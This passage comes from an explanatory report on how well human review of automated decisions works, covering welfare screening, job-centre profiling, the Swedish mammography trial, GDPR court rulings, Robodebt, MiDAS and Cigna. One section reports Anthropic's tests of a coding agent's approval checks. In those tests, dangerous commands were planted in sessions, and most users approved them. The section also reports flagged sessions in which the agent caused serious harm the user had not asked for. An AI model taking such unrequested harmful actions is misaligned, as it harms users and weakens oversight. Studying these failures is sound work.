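The screen-in rate for cases that deserved the mandatory label rose from 58% before the tool arrived to 71% afterwards, a rise De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute to the tool. It is slightly puzzling, then, that workers with the tool screened in such cases at about the same rate whatever score they saw. Either the groups were too small to show a difference, or something besides the displayed score changed that month.

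De-Arteaga and colleagues point to working conditions that probably helped. Workers heard the call and could look up the correct family history in the county's records. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so it's uncertain whether later recruits would do as well. The workers seem to have corrected for the fault case by case without realising that the tool was faulty. If the tool had displayed its inputs, they might have found the fault, but they might also have trusted the display and stopped opening the records.

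People may also override ratings more often for one group than for another. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite Alex Albright's finding that Kentucky judges making bail decisions overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. After Allegheny County introduced its tool, the overall screen-in rate fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children. Among cases that should have had the mandatory label, the rate rose for both groups, slightly more for white children, and did not vary with neighbourhood poverty. These comparisons show no sign that workers' use of the tool widened the gap, but they can't show whether the calls and records were fair to begin with.

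### Clerks who almost never disagreed

Poland's job centres used a much simpler system from 2014 to 2019. It sorted unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could apply for. GISWatch, an annual review of digital rights, reports that each answer earned between 0 and 8 points and that the total decided the profile. The system put about a third of people in the third profile, according to HIIG, a Berlin research institute. That profile was for people with serious difficulties such as addiction or chronic illness, and in practice job centres offered them little.

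The clerk who conducted the interview could accept or refuse the computer's result. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* cites early statistics indicating that clerks changed the result in just under 1 in 100 cases, but it doesn't give the total number of decisions. Clerks mostly lacked the time to consider each case, and some feared trouble with their supervisors if anyone later questioned a change.

The people who worked with the profiles didn't think they were nearly always right, though such accuracy could have explained that rate. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. The state audit office found profiling ineffective and potentially discriminatory, partly because single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to end up in the third profile. The government agreed to abolish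 it after a defeat in the Constitutional Court.

The 1% figure also leaves out some of the clerks' influence. Clerks had to match each spoken answer to a fixed list, such as 22 possible obstacles to finding work, and their choice affected the score. AlgorithmWatch reports that in some cases staff may have adjusted decisions to meet the unemployed person's expectations. If a clerk changed the profile by choosing a different answer, the records would not show an override. Nobody seems to have measured whether overrides or changed answers helped people find work.

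Overriding the system took extra effort in both places. In Allegheny, workers needed a supervisor's signature to drop a mandatory case. Unlike their counterparts, though, they had the time and independent information to form their own view.

### Why an override rate proves little

Without the evaluation and the audit, an outsider could not have told whether Poland's clerks were inattentive or its profiles were good. Suppose three hospitals each use a hiring tool that makes 10,000 proposals, and recruiters at each hospital override 100, so all three report an override rate of 1%.

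| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals | 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Wrong proposals that recruiters catch | 80 | 80 | 8 |
| Right proposals that they overturn | 20 | 20 | 92 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Errors left after review | 40 | 940 | 184 |
| Expected catches among 100 planted errors | 80 | 8 | 8 |
| Expected errors in 300 accepted proposals | 0.6 | 28 | 2.8 |

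Hospital A has a good tool and attentive recruiters. Hospital B has a poor tool and recruiters who miss 92% of its errors. Hospital C has a tool as good as Hospital A's, but its recruiters override it almost at random and introduce more errors than they correct.

Checking the overrides would show that most of those at Hospital C are mistakes. It would not distinguish A from B, because 80 of the 100 overrides are correct at each. An auditor also has to examine the proposals that recruiters accepted.

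Planted errors can show that recruiters at Hospitals B and C catch very few errors, provided the planted ones are about as hard to spot as real ones, but they can't show how good the tool is. To find that out, the auditor could ask specialists to re-examine 300 randomly chosen proposals that recruiters accepted, or wait to see how the decisions turn out. About 28 errors in the sample would indicate Hospital B, whose provider needs to repair the tool. Hospital C needs to change how its recruiters work, or stop asking them to review every proposal.

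An assessor could not tell the three hospitals apart by override rate alone, but could if the standard also required the results of tests with planted errors and a sample of accepted outputs.

### Approving what coding agents do

Software developers now approve or reject automated actions many times a day. Claude Code, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic, writes programs and runs commands on a user's computer. Until August 2026, its default settings required the user to approve each action. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic published the figure to explain why it was replacing most of the requests with an automated check.

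A 97% approval rate is as ambiguous as Poland's 99%, since most commands are probably harmless. But the same company also planted errors in sessions with 1,053 testers hired through a research vendor. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not what for.

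Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but testers who got through more requests may also have been quicker or less careful from the start. None of the testers' own projects were at risk, so developers might do better on code they care about.

The automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers refused only 6 that it allowed, so using both checks would have stopped 943 commands, hardly more than the automated check alone. The programmer Simon Willison, commenting independently, agrees that constant confirmation requests don't lead to safe behaviour, but points out that the automated check still let 11% through.

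This comparison included only dangerous commands, so it doesn't measure how often the check blocks safe ones. Anthropic reports that developers who use the automated mode ship about 25% more code changes. This suggests that false alarms don't severely disrupt their work, but developers who chose that mode may differ from those who didn't.

Anthropic had a model grade the harm in real sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Because the sample contains only flagged sessions and users chose their own mode, these percentages can't be used to estimate rates in ordinary use or to compare the two methods fairly.

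The approval rate also excludes users who no longer see the requests. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users had at some point either used that setting or clicked "don't ask again" for a type of command. Too many approval requests had led many users to remove the safeguard altogether.

Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for tasks, compared with 3% of individual requests. A user may reject a plan simply because she wants something different, so 39% isn't a rate of errors caught. But the difference suggests that the same people can be selective when a question is rarer and easier to understand.

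Interruptions give another view of the same users. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an earlier analysis of its own product, found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. Among those with around 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Yet experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for newcomers. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

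Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but people who stay for 750 sessions may have worked that way from the start. An interruption also doesn't necessarily catch an error. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions classified by a model, users were supplying missing context or corrections in 32% of cases and reacting to a slow, stuck or excessive agent in 17%. Some interrupted because they already had all the help they needed. A company that wanted to show that its users supervise an agent well would have to count the harmful actions those users failed to interrupt.

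### Sweden's trial of selective second reading

The strongest evidence from a working service comes from breast screening in southwest Sweden, where the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned 105,934 women to two ways of reading their scans. In the control group, two radiologists read every scan, as is standard in Europe. In the other group, an AI system scored each scan from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the scans that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest.

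This is a cautious form of selective review, because a person still read every scan and the score determined only whether a scan got a second reader. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, reported how the scores divided the reading work for the first 39,996 women in the AI group.

| AI score | Share of scans | Radiologists | Cancers found |
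|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 76.2% | One | 6 |
| 8–9 | 15.9% | One | 30 |
| 10 | 7.2% | Two | 208 |
| None, because the software failed | 0.8% | Two, without AI | 0 |

Radiologists found one cancer in every 14 scans with a score of 10, but only one in about 5,000 scans with a score of 7 or less. A second reader is therefore more useful in the first group. The rule in the last row is also worth copying into a standard, because it automatically increased human review when the software failed.

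The radiologists could see the score before they read each scan. For scans scored 8 or higher, the system also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists had instructions to read the scan before displaying the marks. Lång and colleagues deliberately used the tendency to be swayed by a machine. They expected high scores to make radiologists look harder and low scores to reduce false alarms.

The radiologists often overruled the system. It flagged the riskiest 1% or so of scans, and they were told to recall these women for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. In the full trial, they recalled only 38.9% of the 655 flagged women (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). Recalling all of them automatically would have raised total recalls in the AI group from 1,110 to about 1,510.

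MASAI's override rate of 61% is easier to interpret than Poland's 1% because MASAI also tracked what happened to the women. Hernström and colleagues confirmed cancers with biopsies, surgical samples and the regional cancer registry. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) later reported the interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

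| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* also reports 12% fewer interval cancers, but the ratio of 0.88 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so there may have been no reduction. The trial did establish that AI-supported reading was not much worse on this measure. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept at most 20% more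 interval cancers, and the upper limit of the confidence interval, an 18% increase, is just inside that margin.

The higher sensitivity, meaning the share of known cancers that screening found, also needs careful interpretation. The rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group, bringing the totals of known cancers to 420 and 355. Random assignment should have given the groups similar numbers of cancers, so most of the 65 extra ones probably also existed in the control group but had not yet been found. Finding such a cancer early may save a life, or it may lead to treatment for one that would never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest grade of in situ cancer, which is reassuring. Most of the extra cancers were small and invasive, and later screening rounds will provide more evidence about their effect.

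MASAI can't separate the effect of selective review from that of the scores and marks. Removing a second reader saves work but is unlikely to find more cancers, so the scores and marks probably account for the extra detection. This is consistent with the Nottingham experiment, in which readers missed more cancers when the AI had missed them too, because the harm on a few misleading scans can be smaller than the benefit on all the others.

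Other ways of dividing the work have done less well. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a meta-analysis, found that systems that sort scans by risk left cancer detection about the same (ratio 1.02, 95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.07) and reduced recalls by 11%. Replacing one of the two readers with an algorithm also left detection about the same, but the effect on recalls ranged from a modest fall to a 90% rise, depending on how disagreements were settled. Detection held steady in the sorting studies partly because each study's threshold was chosen to preserve the existing programme's sensitivity.

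### What other fields would need to copy

The MASAI trial ran under conditions that a hospital's recruitment department lacks. Fourteen of its 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience reading screening scans, and 11 read over 5,000 a year. Lång and colleagues allowed only those with more than two years' experience to read alone. They caution that results may differ where readers have less experience, and that radiologists could rely on the system too much over time. The trial also used only one reading centre, one make of scanner and one AI product.

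The researchers decided in advance where to spend the radiologists' time and what result would be unacceptable. They could have stopped the trial if detection in the AI group had fallen from the usual 5 cancers per 1,000 women to 3. A standard could require a hiring tool's provider to set a similar limit, and to have someone independent agree to it, before the tool goes into use.

The outcomes are the hardest part to reproduce in hiring. When a radiologist misses a cancer, the woman will often develop symptoms and the registry will record the diagnosis, but a hospital that wrongly rejects a billing clerk never learns of its mistake because the clerk finds work elsewhere.

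An employer can create some of the missing data. Suppose the hospital's tool and recruiters reject 2,000 applicants a year. The hospital could pick 100 of them at random and interview them along with the applicants it had already accepted, without telling the interviewers which ones had been rejected. If 12 of the 100 proved suitable, the hospital could estimate that it had wrongly rejected about 240 people that year, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 140 to 400. At an hour each, the extra interviews would take 100 hours of staff time, and they would give the 12 suitable applicants the interview they should have had.

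## Court rulings and official inquiries into automated decisions

The hospital may never discover that it wrongly rejected the billing clerk, but she may suspect it and complain. Courts and public inquiries that hear such complaints can make an organisation produce its records and explain what its reviewers did, a power researchers usually lack. They also have to decide how much a person must do before a decision no longer legally counts as automated.

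### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them to a similar degree. The preamble's two examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention.

The article has three exceptions, which allow an organisation to fully automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must provide its own suitable safeguards.

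Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. An organisation that adds a real reviewer falls outside the article, so it doesn't need to rely on one of the exceptions, and the person loses the rights that come with them. This gives organisations a reason to add a reviewer who does very little. In 2018, European data protection authorities adopted guidelines meant to prevent this. Under the guidelines, the review must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. But the guidelines don't bind courts, and they set no minimum review time or standard of accuracy.

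### A score that decides the outcome

*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), decided by the Court of Justice of the EU, concerned credit scores produced by SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculates how likely people are to repay and sells the scores to banks and other firms. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked the agency what data it held on her and demanded that it erase some entries she said were incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that its clients made the decisions.

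The Court set out three conditions for Article 22 to apply: there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must affect the person significantly. The Court interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. The score met the second condition because a computer produced it. On the third condition, the German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The Court concluded that where a score plays a "determining role" in granting credit, producing the score is already an automated decision.

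The Court's main argument was that a narrower reading would leave a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would owe the applicant no explanation of the score, and the bank couldn't give her one because it generally doesn't know how the agency calculated the score. The Court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

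The SCHUFA ruling makes it harder to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having a person sign the refusal letter. If a hospital's recruiters reject almost everyone who scores below 60, a court could treat the score itself as the decision. But Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the outcome in SCHUFA rested on a factual finding about how closely banks follow the score. Lenders who depart from the score more often might get a different result.

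The override rate is important evidence, even though it doesn't show whether reviewers agreed with a score after careful thought or just rubber-stamped it. The Court did not have to decide whether careful agreement would take a score outside Article 22, because nobody had asked it about the work of bank staff.

### Two reviewers and a "purely symbolic act"

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined the role of human reviewers in April 2023, in three linked cases against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. One concerned four Uber drivers, three based in the United Kingdom and one in Portugal, whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. According to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a summary of the first ruling in the case, Uber's software flagged suspicious behaviour, and the company closed an account only after two members of its risk team agreed. The lower court accepted that these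 decisions were not solely automated.

The appeal court disagreed, finding that the reviews were "not… much more than a purely symbolic act" (Fountain Court Chambers, 2023). Uber had no personal contact with the drivers before closing their accounts, and it did not show the court what qualifications and knowledge its reviewers had. The closures therefore counted as solely automated even though two people had approved each one.

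Uber lost partly because it couldn't show what its reviewers had done. A log of which evidence each reviewer opened, what she concluded and why would have given the judges more information, whether it supported Uber or the drivers' account.

The other two cases, brought by six Uber drivers and about three Ola drivers, concerned access to data. Across the three cases, the court classed several kinds of decision as automated, including assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers and scoring the probability of fraud, according to a summary from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. It granted most of the drivers' requests for information, as Metikoš notes in a commentary on the rulings, *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (2023). Uber was slow to comply, and in October 2023 a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each day of delay, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam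 Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

A much larger penalty followed in August 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers between 2018 and 2022. *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator CNIL, attributes the finding to a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber suspended drivers for suspected fraud or deactivated them for low ratings. If the authority has the facts right, this case was legally easier than the one in 2023, because there was no reviewer to assess. Uber told Reuters that its policies include human review, and it has appealed. The European Data Protection Board confirms that there is no final judicial decision yet.

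### What an organisation must explain

A person who wants to contest a decision needs to know how the organisation reached it. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The score it disclosed suggested that her credit was good, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

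In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a woman whose credit had been assessed automatically was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The explanation had to let her understand which of her data the credit agency had used and how. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that handing over an algorithm is not enough, because an explanation has to be concise and intelligible. It could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

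The Court based its reasoning on the right to contest a decision, which people can't use effectively without knowing the reasons for it. It also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access to information when disclosure would reveal a trade secret. A company that claims secrecy must give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see.

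An explanation like this could help the billing clerk. If the hospital told her that three more years of experience would have raised her score from 54 to 71, she would see that the tool had missed a job. She could also request the work history the tool extracted, because the GDPR separately lets people check that personal data about them are correct. A list of the tool's general criteria would not let her spot the missing job or check her data.

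But the right to this explanation depends on Article 22. If the recruiter's review was real, the GDPR does not require the hospital to give the explanation, and the clerk would have to rely on the AI Act's right to an explanation once that right applies to hiring tools.

### Changes to the test

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The new version would replace the individual right with a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). It would also state that a company may fully automate a decision even if a human could have made it. This would mainly loosen the exception for contracts, since a lender could no longer fail the necessity test merely because it employs loan officers.

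Governments have resisted the change. An early compromise draft in the Council, which represents the member states, no longer contained it, according to the digital-rights network EDRi in *The Digital Omnibus*. The Council settled its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026) and will next negotiate with the European Parliament and the Commission, according to White in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The existing Article 22 and the rulings on it apply until any agreed change becomes law.

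The United Kingdom changed its rules on automated decisions in 2025, introducing a test of "meaningful" human involvement. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling. Ministers can specify in regulations what does or doesn't count as meaningful.

The UK test resembles the one the Amsterdam court applied, but failing it has milder consequences. British organisations may now make most solely automated decisions if they provide the required safeguards, though the stricter rules still apply to sensitive data such as health records. Organisations in the EU still have to qualify for an exception to make solely automated decisions.

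### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a well-documented example of what can happen when a government removes human review. The scheme compared the income that welfare recipients had reported with their tax records to identify and recover supposed overpayments. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax records often gave only a total for a longer period, so the scheme divided that total evenly across the fortnights.

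Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and received benefits for the other half. Her tax record shows A$13,000, which averages A$500 a fortnight over the year. She truthfully reported no income while on benefits, but the calculation attributes A$500 of undeclared income to each of those 13 fortnights, or A$6,500 in all. Anyone with irregular work could get a false debt this way.

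Before the scheme, officers investigated selected mismatches and could obtain payslips from employers. They also used averaging, but on a much smaller scale. Under the scheme, the welfare department largely stopped gathering this evidence and left recipients to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips several years old. From September 2016, an online system calculated debts automatically if people didn't respond or confirmed the annual figure. The department went from about 20,000 such checks a year to as many as 20,000 a week. Its first letters omitted the number of the dedicated helpline.

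When Australia's Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it said about 433,000 people had unlawful debts totalling roughly A$1.76 billion. The government had collected about A$751 million of this from about 381,000 of them.

The scheme lasted until 2019 despite earlier warnings. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging might be unlawful without a change in the law. Recipients began complaining publicly in late 2016, and from 2017 members of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals ruled that an average didn't prove a debt. The department neither appealed against those rulings nor applied them to other people. It conceded the point only in November 2019, when Deanna Amato, a recipient, challenged her debt in the Federal Court with help from Legal Aid.

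The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Its account shows why restoring human review would not have been enough. In an early phase from 2015, staff handled cases manually and still applied income averages when recipients didn't supply details. A reviewer instructed to treat an average as proof of income will confirm a wrong debt even if she checks the arithmetic carefully.

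### Michigan's fraud system

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. Agency staff had previously judged whether a discrepancy in someone's claim was fraud, which requires intent. For nearly two years, MiDAS decided many of these cases without staff involvement.

When the system found that a claimant's information didn't match an employer's, it could spread earnings evenly over a quarter, much as Robodebt did over a year. It then sent the claimant a short multiple-choice questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether they had intentionally given false information. The questionnaire often went to an online account that the claimant had stopped checking after finding work. The system could automatically find anyone who didn't reply within ten days guilty of fraud. The penalty was up to four times the disputed benefits,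 plus interest, and the state could take it from wages and tax refunds.

Claimants appealed, and lawyers and journalists noticed how many of the claimants had done nothing wrong. A federal lawsuit followed in 2015. The agency stopped making automatic fraud findings that year and later reviewed those it had already made.

| How the agency had decided | Fraud findings reviewed | Share that were wrong | Approximate number wrong |
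|---|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

Errors were less common where a person had taken part (second row), but more than four in ten of those findings were still wrong. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so the difference can't be attributed to human review alone. In 2022 the state agreed to a US$20 million settlement with people whose money it had wrongly seized.

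Neither the Robodebt failure nor the MiDAS failure depended on machine learning. Robodebt's central error was a simple division, and MiDAS largely followed rules that people had written. Better models would not have helped Robodebt's victims, because the department had stopped collecting the payslips that would have cleared them. Officials in both places treated a failure to respond as an admission. A standard limited to systems that learn from data would not have covered either scheme unless it defined AI very broadly.

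### Alleged bulk approval at Cigna

Officials in Australia and Michigan removed most of the human review, while doctors at the American health insurer Cigna allegedly stayed in the process but did almost no reviewing. The investigative newsroom ProPublica reported in March 2023 that a system called PxDx compared the code for a test or procedure with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay. If they didn't match, the claim went to a company doctor, who could reject it in a batch with others without opening the patient's file.

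According to ProPublica, Cigna's doctors rejected over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna reportedly predicted in company documents that only 5% of patients would appeal, so very few wrong rejections would have been reviewed.

Cigna disputes this account. It describes PxDx as simple sorting software for routine, low-cost procedures, and says the review takes place after treatment, so no patient is denied care because of it. In some cases, a mismatched code may be all the information a doctor needs. But if the average of 1.2 seconds is right, doctors could not have read the medical record in most cases.

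Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, in *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed some of their claims and allowed others to proceed, including a claim that the insurance plans required a medical director to decide whether care was medically necessary. At that stage, a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true. The ruling therefore means that approving denials in bulk could breach the plans if the patients prove it happened. The judge did not decide whether doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each denial, as the patients allege.

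### The signs of real review

The rulings and inquiries point to five conditions that separate real review from a formality: the reviewer has the authority to change the result, access to the facts, enough time and the necessary competence, and someone can find out the reasons for the decision. In draft guidance from 2025, the Dutch data protection authority argued that reviewers must also use their authority to change the result when a case warrants it, according to PPC Land.

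A technical standard can turn parts of each sign into a requirement.

| Sign | Case in which it mattered | What a standard could require | What would remain outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Robodebt staff applied averages under instructions | An override that takes no more steps than a confirmation | Whether managers punish people who use it |
| Facts | Robodebt stopped collecting payslips | The source document beside the output, and a warning when evidence is missing | Whether the organisation pays staff to find missing evidence |
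| Time | Cigna's alleged 1.2 seconds | A tested minimum time for a competent review, and logs of time spent | How many cases each reviewer gets |
| Competence | Uber did not show what its reviewers knew | A test on known errors in the tool's own output | Whom the organisation hires |
| Reasons | Dun & Bradstreet's explanation didn't fit the refusal | A record of the data and rules actually applied | Whether a reviewer's written reason was her real one |

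Most of the last column concerns the deployer. European product standards address deployers mainly through the provider's instructions, while a judge can look at the whole arrangement, including workloads and what managers told staff. The AI Act's presumption of conformity doesn't extend to the GDPR, so a hospital could buy a tool that meets every harmonised standard and still lose a case under Article 22 if it lets recruiters spend eight seconds on each file.

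Judges generally look for the conditions of good review, and none of these rulings depended on the share of wrong outputs that reviewers caught. The experienced readers in the Nottingham mammography study met most of these conditions, but the AI still misled them. An organisation with all five signs could therefore satisfy a court and still need the tests with planted errors described earlier.

This evidence also over-represents failures, because nobody has a reason to sue when review works. It must still miss many failures, since a case reaches court only if someone suspects a mistake and has the means to pursue it. The complaint behind the 2026 fine came from 171 French drivers who had a human-rights organisation to act for them. Dutch survey research reported by PPC Land found that nearly two in five residents didn't know they could ask for human intervention.

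Court judgments and official inquiries are good evidence of how human review fails, but not of how often. They also don't show that reducing review is always harmful. Sweden's breast-screening trial safely reduced human review within limits the researchers had set beforehand. Robodebt's officials, by contrast, started the scheme despite a legal warning and continued it after tribunals ruled against it.

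## Studies of how standards are written and whether certification changes conduct

Courts usually hear about a worthless human review of an automated decision after someone has lost a job or paid a debt they did not owe. Standards are meant to work earlier, while the provider is still building the system. How well they work depends on who writes them and whether companies that follow them behave differently.

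### From request to citation

The European Commission sent its first request for AI standards to CEN and CENELEC on 22 May 2023, before the AI Act was law, and issued a revised version in 2025. In February 2026, the Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, that seven Commission officials follow the committee JTC 21 as observers, explaining the law and commenting on drafts. CEN and CENELEC must also report to the Commission every six months.

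After the Enquiry and any formal vote, the Commission decides whether to cite the standard, using a checklist it agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Some of the checklist's criteria could determine what a standard on human review may contain.

One criterion is that a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices. A standard would arguably fail this criterion if it let the provider of a hiring tool declare any catch rate and then pass by meeting it. Another criterion is that tests should be reproducible. A test with planted errors can be reproducible if enough reviewers take part.

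A third criterion, that requirements should concern the product's design and properties and not a company's "competence or resources", is more of an obstacle. A clause requiring a hospital to employ enough recruiters to read every doubtful file would probably break this rule, which helps explain why the drafts deal so little with staffing. The Commission can't be applying the rule literally, though, because the one AI standard it has cited, EN 18286, is entirely about how a company organises itself. The likely reason is that Article 17 of the Act requires providers to have a quality management system.

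The European Parliament or a member state can formally object that a cited standard doesn't satisfy the law, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. By then, providers may have relied on the standard for months.

### Why the drafts are late

The original deadline of April 2025 gave CEN and CENELEC less than two years from the request. The Commission estimates that European standards take six years on average (EUbusiness, *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness*, 2026). JTC 21 had a head start because it was set up in 2021, but the deadline was still very optimistic. Standards are delayed in other fields too, and EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service, notes that such delays are on a list of the "Terrible Ten" barriers to the single market.

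The European Commission (2025) acknowledged that building fundamental rights into a product-safety law might be a new challenge for the drafters. Engineers have much less experience specifying when a hiring tool interferes with someone's rights than how hot a kettle's handle may get.

In February 2025, two months before the deadline, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. The European Commission reports that they found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. Fixing these problems takes substantial revision. For example, if the logging draft and the human-oversight draft each assume that the other covers a reviewer's confirmations, the drafters have to reopen both.

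In November 2025 the Commission proposed linking the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of support such as harmonised standards, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Providers would not have had to comply without a standard, but the date on which people gained legal protection would have depended partly on how fast a private committee worked. The EU eventually chose fixed dates.

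### A shortcut and its cost

CEN and CENELEC had already taken exceptional measures of their own in October 2025. They allowed drafts to skip the formal vote and asked JTC 21 to set up a small group to finish six of the most delayed texts. They aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. That plan has largely failed, since only the quality management standard was in place at the start of December.

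CEN and CENELEC defend the shortcut by saying that the small group consists of experts who were already active in the committee. The group's drafts go back to the working groups for final comments and then to the Enquiry, which remains open to everyone. CEN and CENELEC also consulted groups representing consumers, workers, small businesses and environmental interests before deciding.

Those safeguards mostly help people already involved in the standards process. An organisation for blind people, for example, might first read the human-oversight draft during the Enquiry and notice that a screen reader can't find the stop button it describes. If the national members approve the draft and skip the formal vote, the objection has to wait for the next version. Meanwhile, the Commission could cite the flawed standard, and providers would have a presumption of conformity even if some reviewers couldn't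 use the button.

JTC 21 is supposed to start work on the next version immediately after publication, so the flaw needn't last. But a provider that has just built its product to the first version will have a reason to resist changes. Delay also causes problems, because without a standard every provider has to guess what "effective" oversight means, and small companies can least afford the lawyers. The shortcut would be easier to defend if it exempted comments that identify a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

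In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new law on standardisation in general, which it expects to cut the average time to set a standard to four years. EUbusiness reports that the proposal would set clearer deadlines and let "interim deliverables" support conformity before the full standard is finished. It would also strengthen the duty to involve civil society, academia and small firms. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) adds that the Commission wants an Expert Centre on European Standardisation to provide "strategic steering". Parliament and the Council have yet to examine the proposal.

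ANEC, which represents consumers in standardisation, accepts that timely standards matter but insists that speed must not weaken inclusiveness or transparency. In CEN and CENELEC's *ANEC’s position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012*, it also calls for a permanent team of assessors from several disciplines inside the Commission. The idea of interim deliverables makes that request more pressing, because someone would have to check an unfinished text if it could help a provider show compliance.

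### Private documents that are part of EU law

Standards bodies are private organisations that own the copyright in their texts and sell copies. Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice have made this harder to sustain.

The first, *James Elliott Construction* (2016), arose after floors and ceilings cracked in a Dublin building. The builder blamed the crushed stone beneath the building and sued the supplier. A harmonised standard covered this kind of stone, and the Irish Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret the standard, although a private body had written it. The Court said it could, because a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Commission has published its reference. It relied partly on the Commission's control over the standard-setting process, including "detailed monitoring" of the standards bodies' work.

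In the second case, two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. CEN and fourteen national bodies supported the Commission in court. In 2024 the Court of Justice ruled for the two non-profits, finding an overriding public interest in disclosure because people need to be able to read the law that applies to them.

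EN 18286 has been in this position since the European Commission cited it in October 2026, but the drafts have not. The Commission argues that a standard has no legal effect before citation, so the 2024 ruling doesn't extend to drafts, minutes or expert contributions. It also argues that disclosing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

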